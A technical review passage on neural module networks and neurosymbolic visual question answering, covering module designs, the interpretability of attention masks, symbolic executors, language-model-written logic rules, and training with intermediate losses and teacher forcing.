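Each type of 2015 module has its own internal structure. Later researchers also tried generic modules, which all share one structure, whatever their function. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) describes two such designs in a common form. Each module takes two inputs, s⁰ and s¹, and if a step has only one input, an array of zeros is used as the other.

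The Residual module comes from Johnson and colleagues' system of 2017. For function k, it computes

h = ReLU(W₃ᵏ ∗ [s⁰; s¹] + b₃ᵏ)

output = ReLU(h + W₁ᵏ ∗ ReLU(W₂ᵏ ∗ h + b₂ᵏ) + b₁ᵏ)

The square brackets stack the two inputs, ∗ is convolution (applying the same small filter at every position), and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first line merges the inputs into h. The second line adds a correction to h, and if the weights in the correction are zero, the module outputs h. Every W and b has the superscript k, so the function "red" shares no weights with the function "blue".

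The Find module adapts the "find" module that Hu and colleagues designed in 2017:

output = ReLU(W₁ ∗ (γ ⊙ ReLU(W₂ ∗ [s⁰; s¹] + b₂)) + b₁)

The module's convolution weights are the same for every word. Only the vector γ changes. It is computed from the word's embedding (a list of numbers that represents the word), and ⊙ multiplies each feature channel by the corresponding entry of γ. Suppose one channel responds to redness and another to roundness, and a red square scores 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. If γ is (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "circle", the same module passes on 0.9 for "red" and 0.1 for "circle". Real channels rarely separate properties this cleanly.

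Because the weights are shared, every word helps to train the module. Berlot-Attwell observes that a Find module in Hu and colleagues' system can use what it learned from dogs when it looks for wolves. The generator can also pass the module a blend of words, because a mix of, say, 80% of the embedding of "red" and 20% of the embedding of "metallic" is another vector of the same kind. Doing the same with Residual modules would mean averaging two complete sets of convolution weights, which Bahdanau and colleagues call highly non-standard and did not try.

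Blending also lets a module do another module's work, as with the "find" module that used the word "right". For "red objects left of the cube", the intended program finds the cube, moves left, and then filters for red. Berlot-Attwell explains that if the word "red" reaches the "move left" module, it may learn to find things that are both red and to the left. The final answer would be right, but the name "move left" would no longer accurately describe what the module does.

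Hu and colleagues compared their modules with the original ones by training both on CLEVR with the same expert layouts. The original modules scored 72.1% and the new ones 78.9%, before any reinforcement learning. On SHAPES the scores were 90.8% and 100%. They attributed the gains to the attention over question words, but the new modules differed in other ways too. For example, they fixed "and" as the minimum of two maps and "or" as the maximum, so these two modules have no parameters to learn and always perform the operations they are named for.

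### What a feature tensor hides

Hu and colleagues' "find" module produces an attention map. Bahdanau and colleagues changed their Find module to produce a feature tensor, an array with many numbers for each position, so that they could connect Find modules in the same way as Residual modules. Whether modules share weights is therefore a separate choice from what they pass to each other, and what they pass matters more for inspection.

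In Johnson and colleagues' system, every module outputs a tensor with 128 numbers for each cell of a 14 × 14 grid, or 25,088 in all. An attention map on the same grid has 196 numbers, each showing how strongly the module has picked out one cell. The tensor's numbers have no assigned meanings, and the next module may use them in any way. A module with one input has two convolutional layers and about 295,000 weights of its own, which give it ample capacity to do more than its name suggests.

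A module's output has to carry more than the location of objects, because only the "scene" module at the start of each branch reads the image. If the program is "find the red things, then report their size", the "size" module has no access to the image, so the output of the "red" module must include size as well as location. It may also have to include shape and material, in case a later module needs them. A reader who wants to know only which objects the module picked out has to separate that information from everything else in the tensor.

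Johnson and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly small changes to the numbers at each position of the final feature tensor would affect the answer scores, and displayed the result as a heat map. To follow the reasoning, they added one module at a time to a question and made a new heat map for each version. The heat maps highlighted the right objects even for complicated descriptions, and replacing a single module, such as "left" with "right", drastically changed both the heat map and the answer. They concluded from this that the modules perform their intended functions.

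Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, accept such heat maps for the end of the network but consider them unreliable for intermediate steps. The gradient flows backward from the answer through every later module before it reaches the one under inspection, so the heat map reflects both what that module produced and what later modules do with its output. When they changed a program's last module from "query color" to "query size", the heat map for an earlier step that should pick out a brown cylinder also changed, although nothing in that step or before it had changed.

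Berlot-Attwell describes another way to read a tensor, used by Liu and colleagues, who adapted Johnson and colleagues' design to outline objects in an image. Because all modules produce arrays of the same shape, Liu and colleagues could attach the final outlining module to any intermediate step and see which objects that step had picked out. Most modules did what their names described, but one had become a preprocessing step for the next. This method works because the final module produces a picture, unlike a module that answers "yes" or "no".

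More recently, researchers have tried to interpret wide features after training. *NeuronEye* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. The autoencoder represents each feature vector using a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Individual units then respond to coherent things such as faces, towers or flags. These units could serve as a vocabulary for reading a tensor, but a person still has to work out what each one stands for, whereas the designer of an attention map decides its meaning in advance.

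Wide tensors may also make the system's answers less accurate. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) found that Johnson and colleagues' modules often failed when arranged in new ways, and suspected that the tensors gave too much capacity to the connections between modules. Their Vector-NMN instead reduces each module's output to a single vector by taking the maximum of each channel over all positions. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) lists scores of 44.8% with tensors and 91.5% with vectors on one type of unfamiliar CLEVR question. Berlot-Attwell cautions that the vector modules also share weights and receive the image directly, so the size of the output may not explain the difference. The smaller output is also not necessarily easier to interpret, and the vectors no longer record where anything is in the image.

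### Transparency by Design

Mascharka and colleagues wanted to match the accuracy of Johnson and colleagues' system using modules that people could inspect. They kept its program generator and list of functions but redesigned the modules around attention masks, their name for attention maps with values between 0 and 1. They call the result a Transparency by Design network, or TbD-net. Most of its modules also receive the image features directly, so the masks do not have to carry information about color or size.

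| Module | Input | Output | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | mask, image features | mask | keep the objects with a given property |
| Relate | mask, image features | mask | move to the area left of, right of, behind or in front of an object |
| Same | mask, image features | mask | find the other objects with the same color, size, shape or material |
| And, Or | two masks | mask | take the intersection or the union |
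| Query | mask, image features | feature tensor | extract a property, count, or check existence |
| Compare | two feature tensors | feature tensor | check whether two properties match |

An Attention module first multiplies the image features by the incoming mask, which sets the features to zero wherever the mask is zero. It then applies two convolutional layers like those in Johnson and colleagues' modules, and a final layer that reduces the 128 channels to one. The module therefore has about as much capacity as theirs, but it can output only one number per cell. Mascharka and colleagues contrast this masking with earlier designs such as Hu and colleagues', in which using attention is optional and a network can learn to ignore the region it has picked out.

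The last layer applies a sigmoid, a function that maps each value to between 0 and 1 independently of the others. A softmax would instead make the values add up to 1. A single car in a picture would then get a weight of 1, two cars would get 0.5 each, and the weights would still add up to 1 in a picture without cars.

The "And" module takes the minimum of two masks and "Or" takes the maximum, so neither has parameters to learn. "Relate" has to move attention across the whole picture, so it uses dilated convolutions, whose filters skip cells to reach further. Its five layers together reach 16 cells in every direction, enough to cross a 14 × 14 grid.

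"Same" is the most complicated. Mascharka and colleagues first gave it a structure like that of "Relate", which performed poorly, they think because it had no way to remember which object the others should match. For "Is anything the same color as the small cube?", the final version works as follows:

1. It finds the cell with the highest value in the incoming mask, which should be the small cube.
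2. It takes the feature vector at that cell and multiplies it, channel by channel, with the vector at every other cell. Channels that encode color should come out high where the colors match.
3. It adds the original mask as an extra channel, so that it can learn to leave out the cube itself.
4. A final layer converts the 129 channels into a new mask.

The last steps of a program are still hard to inspect, because "Query" and "Compare" produce tensors. Mascharka and colleagues do not consider this a problem, since "what shape" does not correspond to any region of a picture. But "Query" also does the counting, so a reader can check which objects reached it but not how it counted them. Subramanian and colleagues later warned that a counting module with access to image features can do work intended for earlier modules.

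TbD-net scored 98.7% on CLEVR at first and 99.1% after two changes, both prompted by inspecting its masks. The masks had faint noise in the background. The "Query" module could work despite this noise, so ordinary training did not penalize it. Mascharka and colleagues added a small penalty on the total weight in the masks, and most of the noise disappeared. They also noticed that the grid was too coarse to separate objects that stood close together. In one picture, the program had to attend to the narrow area behind one object and in front of another. On a 14 × 14 grid the mask was blurred and the system answered "sphere", but on a 28 × 28 grid it correctly answered "cylinder". The penalty alone lowered accuracy slightly, to 98.5%, so the gain came with the finer grid.

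| Modules | Passed between modules | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Andreas and colleagues, 2015 design, expert layouts | attention maps | 72.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2017 | attention maps | 83.7% |
| Johnson and colleagues, 2017, all gold programs | feature tensors | 96.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2018, expert layouts | attention maps | 96.5% |
| Mascharka and colleagues, 2018 | attention masks | 99.1% |

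Readable modules were about 13 points less accurate in 2017, but results from 2018 suggest that other differences explain most of this gap. Hu and colleagues' 2018 system, Stack-NMN, used nearly the same modules as their 2017 system, but with soft layouts and features from ResNet-101, a stronger image network that Johnson and colleagues had also used. Mascharka and colleagues used ResNet-101 too and trained their modules on gold programs, which made their system comparable to Johnson and colleagues' best. On CLEVR at least, attention masks did not reduce accuracy.

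### How good the masks are

Mascharka and colleagues also proposed a way to score masks. They generated 1,000 new CLEVR images with 10,000 questions and compared the masks from the Attention modules with the true outlines of the objects. An attended region counts as correct if its center of mass, the average position of its weight, falls on an object the module should have picked out. Precision is the share of attended regions that are correct, and recall is the share of these target objects that the module picked out.

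| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| With the penalty on mask weight | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| With the penalty and the finer grid | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first version's low precision came mostly from background noise, and on objects alone its precision was already 0.95. That version still answered 98.7% of the questions correctly, so high accuracy does not guarantee clean masks. The measure is also rather lenient because it uses centers of mass, so a mask that covers only the middle of an object passes as easily as one that covers all of it. The scores do not cover "Relate" and "Same", for which Mascharka and colleagues published only examples.

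A module can produce good masks on familiar pictures without having learned the concept it is named for. In CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR, cubes and cylinders have different sets of colors during training and swap them for the test. In one test picture, the mask for "cube" covered the gray and blue cubes, missed a cyan one, and put some weight on a brown cylinder. In training, the system had seen brown cubes but no cyan cubes or brown cylinders. The mask for "brown" was correct for every shape. The masks made it easy to see that the "cube" module had partly learned a set of colors. Over many pictures, the system identified an object's shape 90% of the time in familiar colors and 22% of the time in swapped ones, while its accuracy on color fell only from 91% to 84%.

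Another test checks whether the answer depends on the region that an attention map highlights. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) applied it to a vision-language model by hiding the image regions with the most attention. Accuracy on V* Bench, a visual question benchmark, fell from 83.8% to 36.5%, but only to 77.7% when the same number of regions were hidden at random. The highlighted regions therefore mattered to the answer, which an overlap score cannot establish. But this test would not show whether a module performed its own step. If the "red" module in the worked example marked every shape, hiding those shapes would ruin the answer too.

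The masks are only useful if people can draw correct conclusions from them. In 2018, Hu and colleagues showed people the intermediate steps of Stack-NMN and of MAC, an integrated network that also works in steps. People rated how clearly they understood each system on a scale from 1 to 4. In a second test, they predicted whether the system would answer correctly, without seeing its answer. The system answered half the examples incorrectly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

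| System | Clarity (1–4) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 |
| Stack-NMN, without expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 |

People found the modular system much clearer than MAC, but this barely helped them predict its failures. They rated the version trained with expert layouts clearest, yet their predictions for it were no better than chance, within the margin of error. Their predictions for the version trained without expert layouts were better than chance, but the margin of error overlaps with that for MAC. Hu and colleagues suspect that a system trained on expert layouts may learn to produce steps that look intuitive to people without using those steps to solve the question.

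## Executors that work on detected objects and symbols

A trained module may not perform the operation it is named for, so some designers first use neural networks to turn the image into a list of labeled objects or a scene graph. The program then works on that description instead of on image features. Counting the rows of a list needs no training, so a programmer can write the "count" step as ordinary code, and a reader can be sure that it counts. The reader still has to check whether the list matches the picture.

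### One question on a table of objects

For the question "How many small things are left of the red cube?" and a picture with five objects, perception might produce the table below. The values are invented, and the position is the distance from the left edge of the picture.

| Object | Color | Shape | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | cube | large | 6 |
| 2 | blue | sphere | small | 2 |
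| 3 | green | cylinder | small | 4 |
| 4 | gray | cube | large | 3 |
| 5 | yellow | sphere | small | 8 |

The program is scene → filter red → filter cube → unique → relate left → filter small → count.

1. "Scene" returns all five rows.
2. "Filter red" and "filter cube" keep only object 1.
3. "Unique" checks that exactly one row is left and passes it on.
4. "Relate left" returns every row with a position below 6, which means objects 2, 3 and 4.
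5. "Filter small" drops the gray cube, which is large.
6. "Count" returns 2.

Suppose the gray cube partly hides the green cylinder and the detector misses the cylinder. Every step still performs the operation it is named for, but the answer is 1. Later steps can't restore the missing row because they have no access to the image. In an attention-based system such as TbD-net, most modules also receive the image features, so a later module can sometimes make up for a poor mask.

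### A deterministic executor

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a system of this kind, NS-VQA, for CLEVR. Its detector outlines each object and predicts its color, shape, size and material, and a second network estimates the object's position in space. The system discards detections with a confidence below 0.9. An LSTM generates the program, and the executor has one Python function for each function that can appear in a program.

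Fixed functions make the generator easier to train because, from the start, a correct program gives the correct answer if perception is right. Yi and colleagues first trained the generator on a few gold programs, drawn evenly from CLEVR's 90 question templates, and then trained it with REINFORCE using only answers. The system scored 74.4% with 90 gold programs, 89.5% with 180 and 99.8% with 270. Johnson and colleagues' system had scored 88.6% with 9,000 gold programs.

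NS-VQA needed fewer programs, but it also needed 4,000 rendered images with an outline and a full set of labels for every object. MAC came within a point of NS-VQA's accuracy without gold programs or object labels, although it needed more questions and answers.

NS-VQA's programs were also more often correct. With 500 gold programs, its generator wrote 88% of programs correctly, whereas Johnson and colleagues' generator got only about half right with 9,000. Yi and colleagues observed that the older system tended to write long, wrong programs that still led to the right answer. But NS-VQA picks a random answer when one function's output has the wrong type for the next, such as a number instead of a list of objects. It chooses from the answers that the program's last function can return, so the program does not explain the choice.

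Exact reasoning also did not stop the perception network from learning a shortcut. On the swapped colors of CLEVR-CoGenT, NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, below TbD-net's 75.4%. The network that labels objects had learned to infer shape from color, so the "shape" column of the table partly recorded color. But the fault was easy to find and repair. Yi and colleagues trained a separate shape network on gray-scale images, which raised accuracy on the swapped colors to 98.4% without any images of the new color combinations or any change to the executor.

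### Learning concepts from answers

Labeling every object in 4,000 images is easy when software renders the images but expensive when they are photographs. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for attribute labels and gold programs. Its system, NS-CL, learns what "red" and "cube" mean from questions and answers, though it still uses a detector trained on 4,000 images with marked boxes.

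Each detected object has a feature vector oᵢ. For each attribute, such as color, a small network u maps this vector into a separate space, and each concept, such as "red", has its own vector v in that space. The better the two vectors align, the more probable it is that the object is red:

P(object i is red) = sigmoid((cos(u_color(oᵢ), v_red) − γ) / τ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and γ and τ are constants that shift and scale it.

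The executor keeps a probability for each object instead of a definite yes or no. "Filter" takes the smaller of two numbers, the probability that the object was in the incoming set and the probability that the concept applies to it. "Exist" takes the highest probability in the set, and "count" adds up all the probabilities. If the two small objects left of the red cube have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the others have 0, the count is 1.7. The correct answer is 2, and because the operations have no learned parameters, training raises both probabilities by adjusting the object and concept vectors.

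The system has to learn the generator and the concepts at the same time, a difficulty that Johnson and colleagues also met with their modules. Mao and colleagues dealt with it by starting with easy examples. They first trained the system on pictures with three objects and questions about single objects, then added questions about relations, and finally used the full range. When they did not increase the number of objects gradually, the learned concepts were no better than guessing. When they did not increase question difficulty gradually, joint training did not converge.

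Once the system had learned the basic concepts, Mao and colleagues ran every valid program for a question and kept those that gave the right answer. Some of these programs were right by luck. For example, the red object left of the sphere may also be the red object left of the cube. Lucky programs fail on other pictures, so the researchers weighted each program by the probability the generator currently gave it, and the lucky ones gradually lost influence.

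NS-CL scored 98.9% on CLEVR after training on 5,000 of the 70,000 training images. TbD-net scored 54.2% and MAC 67.3% with a tenth of the training images. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to their executor not having to learn how to carry out a step. This is also a reason to be cautious about the comparison, because they gave NS-CL its operations and the list of concept words in advance, while MAC had to learn the equivalent from data.

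They also trained NS-CL on pictures with fewer than six objects and questions with short programs, then tested it on pictures and questions of every size. It scored 98.8%, against 91.9% for TbD-net. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) still presents this kind of generalization as a strength of the approach. However, all the systems with explicit programs used a generator trained on the full dataset. The test therefore shows that perception and execution generalize to larger pictures and longer programs, but it doesn't test whether the generator can parse questions longer than those it was trained on.

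The swapped colors of CLEVR-CoGenT were also a problem for NS-CL. Mao and colleagues report that it classifies shapes by color if it learns its concepts directly from the biased pictures. It reached 98.9% on the swapped colors because they used attribute networks they had pretrained and frozen.

### Four modules for a scene graph

NS-VQA's table lists objects but not the relations between them. The executor can work out "left of" from coordinates, but it cannot work out "riding" or "holding" that way. Shi, Zhang and Li (2018), in *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs*, used a scene graph instead, with objects as its nodes and relations as its edges. They call their modules XNMs and need only four types:

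| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| AttendNode | gives each object a weight between 0 and 1 for a query such as "cube" |
| AttendEdge | gives each ordered pair of objects a weight for a relation such as "left" |
| Transfer | moves weight from objects to other objects along the chosen relations |
| Logic | combines weights: the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or", one minus the weight for "not" |

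"Transfer" is a single matrix multiplication:

a′ = norm(Wᵀa)

The vector a holds the current weight of each object, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the relation from object i to object j. If any result exceeds 1, norm divides all the results by the largest. In the example above, suppose the red cube has a weight of 1 and AttendEdge gives weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 to the "left" edges from the cube to objects 2, 3 and 4. These three objects then receive those weights, and the others receive 0. TbD-net uses a stack of dilated convolutions for the same step. Shi and colleagues report that their modules have 10 to 100 times fewer parameters than earlier ones.

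With gold scene graphs and gold programs, XNM scored 100% on both CLEVR and CLEVR-CoGenT. This confirms that four simple modules are enough for all the reasoning in CLEVR. The perfect score on CLEVR-CoGenT cannot support Shi and colleagues' other claim, that separating perception from reasoning prevents visual shortcuts, because a system given correct labels has no need to infer a shape from a color. NS-VQA's result on the same dataset shows what can happen when a network supplies the labels.

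### Logical rules written by language models

Answer-set programming is a form of logic programming in which a programmer writes facts and if-then rules, and a solver works out what follows from them. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, describe VQA systems that use such a solver as the executor. Vision networks turn the image into facts about objects, and a parser turns the question into facts about steps. A general set of rules, called a theory, defines what each kind of step does. In slightly simplified notation, one of the rules for CLEVR is

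selected(T+1, X) :- filter_small(T), selected(T, X), size(X, small)

The part after ":-" is the condition. If step T is "filter small", an object X passes to the next step when it was already selected and its size is small. The same theory is used for every question in a dataset, with 72 rules for CLEVR and 60 for GQA.

Writing these rules by hand is slow, and a new type of question needs new rules. To test whether a language model could help, Eiter and colleagues deleted all the rules for one operation and gave the model up to ten examples from which to restore them. If a proposed rule contained a syntax error or led to the wrong answer, the model received the solver's output and tried again. A new rule also had to keep the answers to earlier examples correct. These checks can catch rules such as one that was meant to verify any attribute of an object but required the object to be burnt.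 With the rules restored by Gemini 3 Pro, the solver correctly answered an average of 99.9% of GQA questions and 100% of CLEVR questions. With the weaker Llama 3 70B, the averages were 88.5% and 94.1%.

In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026), language models wrote the whole theory. Each model started with an empty file and had one hour, 100 training examples and access to the solver. The table gives the average accuracy of three runs, each scored on 200 unseen questions.

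| Author of the theory | CLEVR | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% |
| People (earlier work) | 100% | 77.5% |

GPT-5's low score on GQA came largely from questions that its theories did not cover, so that the solver derived no answer at all.

A person can check such a system's facts against the picture, its steps against the question, and its rules against common sense. The solver applies the rules exactly, and they need checking only once because they don't change from question to question. They are worth reading even when the score is perfect. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues published a GQA theory by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that answered all 200 test questions correctly, but some of its rules are plainly wrong. One classifies a scene as indoors if it contains a window or a door, which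 would misclassify many street photographs. Another, for comparing two objects, returns the first or the second according to a flag in the question, without checking the attribute being compared.

The scoring also hides some faults. The theory must give a single answer to a yes/no question, but for an open question the correct answer only has to be among those the solver derives. If a picture contains a black dog and a white dog, the published theory gives both colors for "What color is the dog?", and the scoring accepts this whichever dog the question was about. Eiter and colleagues acknowledge that they validate rules by testing, not by formal proof.

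Both groups computed these scores from the datasets' own scene graphs and gold programs, so the scores measure the quality of the rules. A complete system that starts from pixels could be much less accurate.

### From rendered scenes to photographs

*LRTA* ("Look, Read, Think, Answer"; Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) is a system for GQA. It detects up to 100 objects and predicts their attributes and the relation between every pair, which forms a scene graph. It then converts the question into a series of instructions, follows them across the graph, and writes its answer as a full sentence.

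With gold scene graphs, LRTA scored 93.1% on GQA's validation questions. Accuracy fell to 78.2% when Liang and colleagues removed attributes from the graphs, and to 61.2% when they also removed relations. Starting from pixels, on another part of GQA, the system scored 54.5%, slightly below LXMERT's 56.2%. With gold instructions but without gold scene graphs, it scored 64.4%. Perception was therefore a much larger obstacle than understanding the question.

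LRTA is also less readable than NS-VQA. To train the whole system from pixels to answers, Liang and colleagues connected its parts with vectors instead of symbols. A person can read each instruction as text, but the text is generated from a vector, and the executor uses only the vector.

Liang and colleagues found signs that LRTA depends more on the question than LXMERT does. When they masked the verbs and prepositions, LRTA's accuracy fell by 26.2 points and LXMERT's by 19.4. Masking attributes lowered LRTA's accuracy by 21.0 points and LXMERT's by 9.4. They conclude that LXMERT relies more on guesses from superficial correlations. The larger drop could also mean that LRTA handles questions with masked words less well, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

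The other systems show a similar contrast between rendered scenes and photographs:

| System | Images | Scene description | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNM | CLEVR, rendered | gold | 100% |
| NS-VQA | CLEVR, rendered | detected | 99.8% |
| NS-CL | CLEVR, rendered | detected | 98.9% |
| NS-VQA | Minecraft, rendered | detected | 87.3% |
| LRTA | GQA, photographs | gold | 93.1% |
| LRTA | GQA, photographs | detected | 54.5% |
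| XNM | VQA v2, photographs | detected | 67.5% |

The datasets differ in difficulty, so the two rows for LRTA are the fairest comparison. Even in the simple world of the video game Minecraft, with only 12 kinds of object, Yi and colleagues found that most wrong answers came from objects mostly hidden behind others. Even small errors add up when a scene has many objects. If perception describes each object correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it describes all ten objects in a scene correctly about 90% of the time. At 90% per object, that falls to about 35%.

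XNM did not use exact labels on VQA v2 because Shi and colleagues considered scene-graph detection too unreliable for photographs. Instead, each node held the features of a detected box, and each edge combined the features of two boxes. AttendNode then had to learn what a dog looks like, as the modules of earlier NMNs did. Mao and colleagues also tried NS-CL on photographs, with questions from VQA v1 and a grammar parser to produce the programs. It did about as well as MAC and a simple baseline, without the large advantage it had on CLEVR.

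A solver can sometimes compensate for uncertain perception. Eiter and colleagues point out that the facts can include several possible labels for an object, and that reasoning can help to choose between them. For example, if a detector outputs both "cube" and "cylinder" as possible labels for a red object, and the question is about "the red cube", the solver can select the reading in which a red cube exists. This does not help with an object that the detector missed.

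The fixed vocabulary is harder to work around. CLEVR has three shapes, two materials and eight colors, so a detector needs only 48 classes to cover every combination. Photographs show too many kinds of objects to list this way, and the language of the questions adds to the problem. Claude's GQA theory needs separate rules for the facts that a laptop is a device, that a teddy bear is a toy and that "he" can refer to a boy. The GQA system that Eiter and colleagues use relaxes the visual limit with CLIP and OWL-ViT, pretrained models that can look for an object given its name as text. Its theory must still include every operation before the question arrives.

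Extra training does not make up for a missing operation either. On the questions that crowd workers wrote about CLEVR images, NS-VQA scored 67.8% after pretraining on 500 gold programs and 67.0% after 18,000. Johnson and colleagues' system, which uses the same set of functions, scored about the same. This suggests that both systems had reached the limit of what those functions can express.

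## Training the modules

Neural modules start with random weights, and most VQA datasets supply only the final answer to each question as a label for training them. Training on that answer alone (end-task supervision) can teach a whole chain of modules, but it does not show which module made a mistake. Intermediate supervision, which also labels the outputs of individual modules, has raised accuracy on GQA. Few other datasets have the annotations it needs, so researchers have looked for ways to do without them.

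### One label for a whole chain

The last module of a program outputs a probability for each possible answer, so the assembled network defines p(y | w, x; θ), the probability of answer y given question w and image x. In 2015, Andreas and colleagues chose the parameters θ of all the modules to make the correct training answers as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | w, x; θ)

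over the training examples. The error passes backward from the last module to the first, as in any other neural network.

Subramanian and colleagues use the program count(filter[black](find[dogs])) to explain why this may not be enough. Suppose that "find" gives box i a probability fᵢ of containing a dog, "filter" gives it a probability bᵢ of being black, and "count" adds up the products:

c = Σᵢ fᵢ bᵢ

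If the correct count is y and the loss is (c − y)², the gradients are

∂L/∂fᵢ = 2(c − y) bᵢ

∂L/∂bᵢ = 2(c − y) fᵢ

Take a picture with two black dogs and a white one, and these invented values:

| Box | fᵢ | bᵢ | Gradient for fᵢ | Gradient for bᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.57 | −1.57 |
| Black dog | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.39 | −0.70 |
| White dog | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.52 |

The count is 1.13 instead of 2. Training raises a value when its gradient is negative, so it correctly raises the score that "find" gives the second black dog. It doesn't correct the score for the white dog, which "find" also missed, because "filter" has multiplied that box by zero. Training also pushes "filter" to classify the white dog as black, although its output for that box was correct. If "find" learned to return only black dogs and "filter" learned to let everything through, the count would still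 be correct.

Other questions can rule out that solution because they use some of the same modules. "How many dogs are there?" uses "find" without "filter", so a "find" module that returned only black dogs would lead to a wrong answer. Andreas and colleagues relied on answers and shared weights together to make each module specialize. This works only if the training questions don't always use the same modules together, since two modules that always appear together can split the computation in any way that gives the right answers.

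The design of the last module also affects the feedback that earlier modules receive. A "count" module that only adds up probabilities sends them direct feedback. A more powerful one that also receives the image features can do the earlier modules' work itself, as Subramanian and colleagues warned, leaving them with little useful feedback. But simple addition can overcount. Twenty boxes that each have a 5% probability of containing a dog add up to one dog, and a dog with several boxes around it is counted more than once. Subramanian and colleagues therefore also tried a module with fewer than 300 parameters that learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes without access to the image features.

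A module trains only on questions that use it. In VQA v1, a module for "color" gets far more training than one for "llama", so a single learning rate is unlikely to suit both. Andreas and colleagues used AdaDelta, which sets a separate learning rate for each weight based on its past gradients, and found that methods of this kind worked substantially better than simple gradient descent.

Another remedy is to have fewer modules. *Curriculum Learning for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu, 2023) reduces the 124 functions in GQA's programs to 32 modules. For example, "ChooseHealthier" and "ChooseOlder" become one module that takes the attribute as an argument. Some modules also share layers. The two relation modules, which differ only in the relation's direction, process words and boxes with the same weights but have separate output layers. *Meta Module Network for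 Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2019) uses one network for every function. The network receives a "recipe" that names the function and its arguments, so every question trains the same weights.

Errors also pass from one module to the next, because each module's input is the output of the module before it, which is close to random early in training. For the question "What color is the apple on the white table?", the "relate" module may pick out a chair instead of the apple. The "query" module then receives the features of a brown chair with the label "red", and training pushes it to answer "red" for brown objects.

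### Teacher forcing and intermediate losses

In *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023), Aissa and colleagues addressed this problem by giving modules correct inputs during training. Their executor has 32 modules. The frozen LXMERT gives them a 768-number vector for each box and each question word. Attention modules such as "Select" output a weight for each box, Boolean modules such as "And" output the probability of "yes", and answer modules such as "QueryName" output a probability for each possible answer.

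Most of the modules are small. "VerifyAttr", which checks whether an object has a given attribute, computes

x = ReLU(W₁t)

y = ReLU(W₂(Va))

output = sigmoid(W₃(x ⊙ y))

Here t is the vector of the attribute word, V holds the box vectors, a holds the incoming attention weights, and each W is a learned matrix. Va is therefore the average of the box vectors, weighted by attention. The "and" module multiplies two probabilities and has no parameters to train.

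Teacher forcing dates from 1989, when Ronald Williams and David Zipser used it to train recurrent networks. In this method, a network that predicts a sequence receives the correct previous item during training instead of its own prediction. Similarly, a module in an NMN receives the correct output of the previous module. For "On what is the animal to the right of the laptop sleeping?", the module that finds objects to the right starts from the laptop even if "Select" mistakenly chose a lamp.

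No correct outputs are available when the system answers a new question, so a module trained only on correct inputs would not learn to handle the other modules' mistakes. Aissa and colleagues therefore choose the module's input at random before each step. In epoch e (the e-th pass through the training data), the module receives the correct input with probability εₑ and the predicted one with probability 1 − εₑ. The value of εₑ falls over the course of training.

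Teacher forcing also stops the gradient wherever it supplies a correct input, because that input does not depend on any module's weights. In a simple chain, the error in the answer reaches a module k steps before the last one only if all k inputs in between are predictions, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. For k = 3, this probability is 0.1% when ε is 0.9, 12.5% when ε is 0.5, and 72.9% when ε is 0.1. Early in training, the first modules of a long program therefore learn almost nothing from the answer.

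Aissa and colleagues fill this gap with intermediate losses:

L = α L_att + β L_bool + γ L_answer

L_att and L_bool measure the errors of the attention and Boolean modules, L_answer measures the error in the final answer, and α, β and γ set their relative importance. Every module with a known correct output now receives its own feedback, even when the gradient from the answer cannot reach it. The loss also accounts for how often each module appears, so that common modules do not dominate rare ones.

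The correct outputs of Boolean modules follow from the answer to the question. Those of attention modules come from GQA's scene graphs, which give the true box of each object. LXMERT, however, uses boxes from a detector, and these rarely match the true ones exactly. The match is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Hard matching marks only the detected box with the highest IoU as correct, while soft matching marks every box above a threshold. If three boxes have IoUs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the hard target is (1, 0, 0) and the soft target is (1, 1, 0). Hard matching therefore penalizes a module for choosing the second box, even if that box also shows the right object.

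The table gives the accuracy of each combination on GQA.

| Training | Hard matching | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing alone | 54.8% | 53.6% |
| Intermediate losses alone | 59.8% | 56.3% |
| Both | 63.0% | 63.2% |

Teacher forcing alone gave the lowest accuracy, which Aissa and colleagues attribute to the blocked gradient. Adding it to the intermediate losses raised accuracy by 3.2 points with hard matching and 6.9 with soft matching. They did not report a run that used neither method, so these results do not show how much either one improves on training with answers alone.

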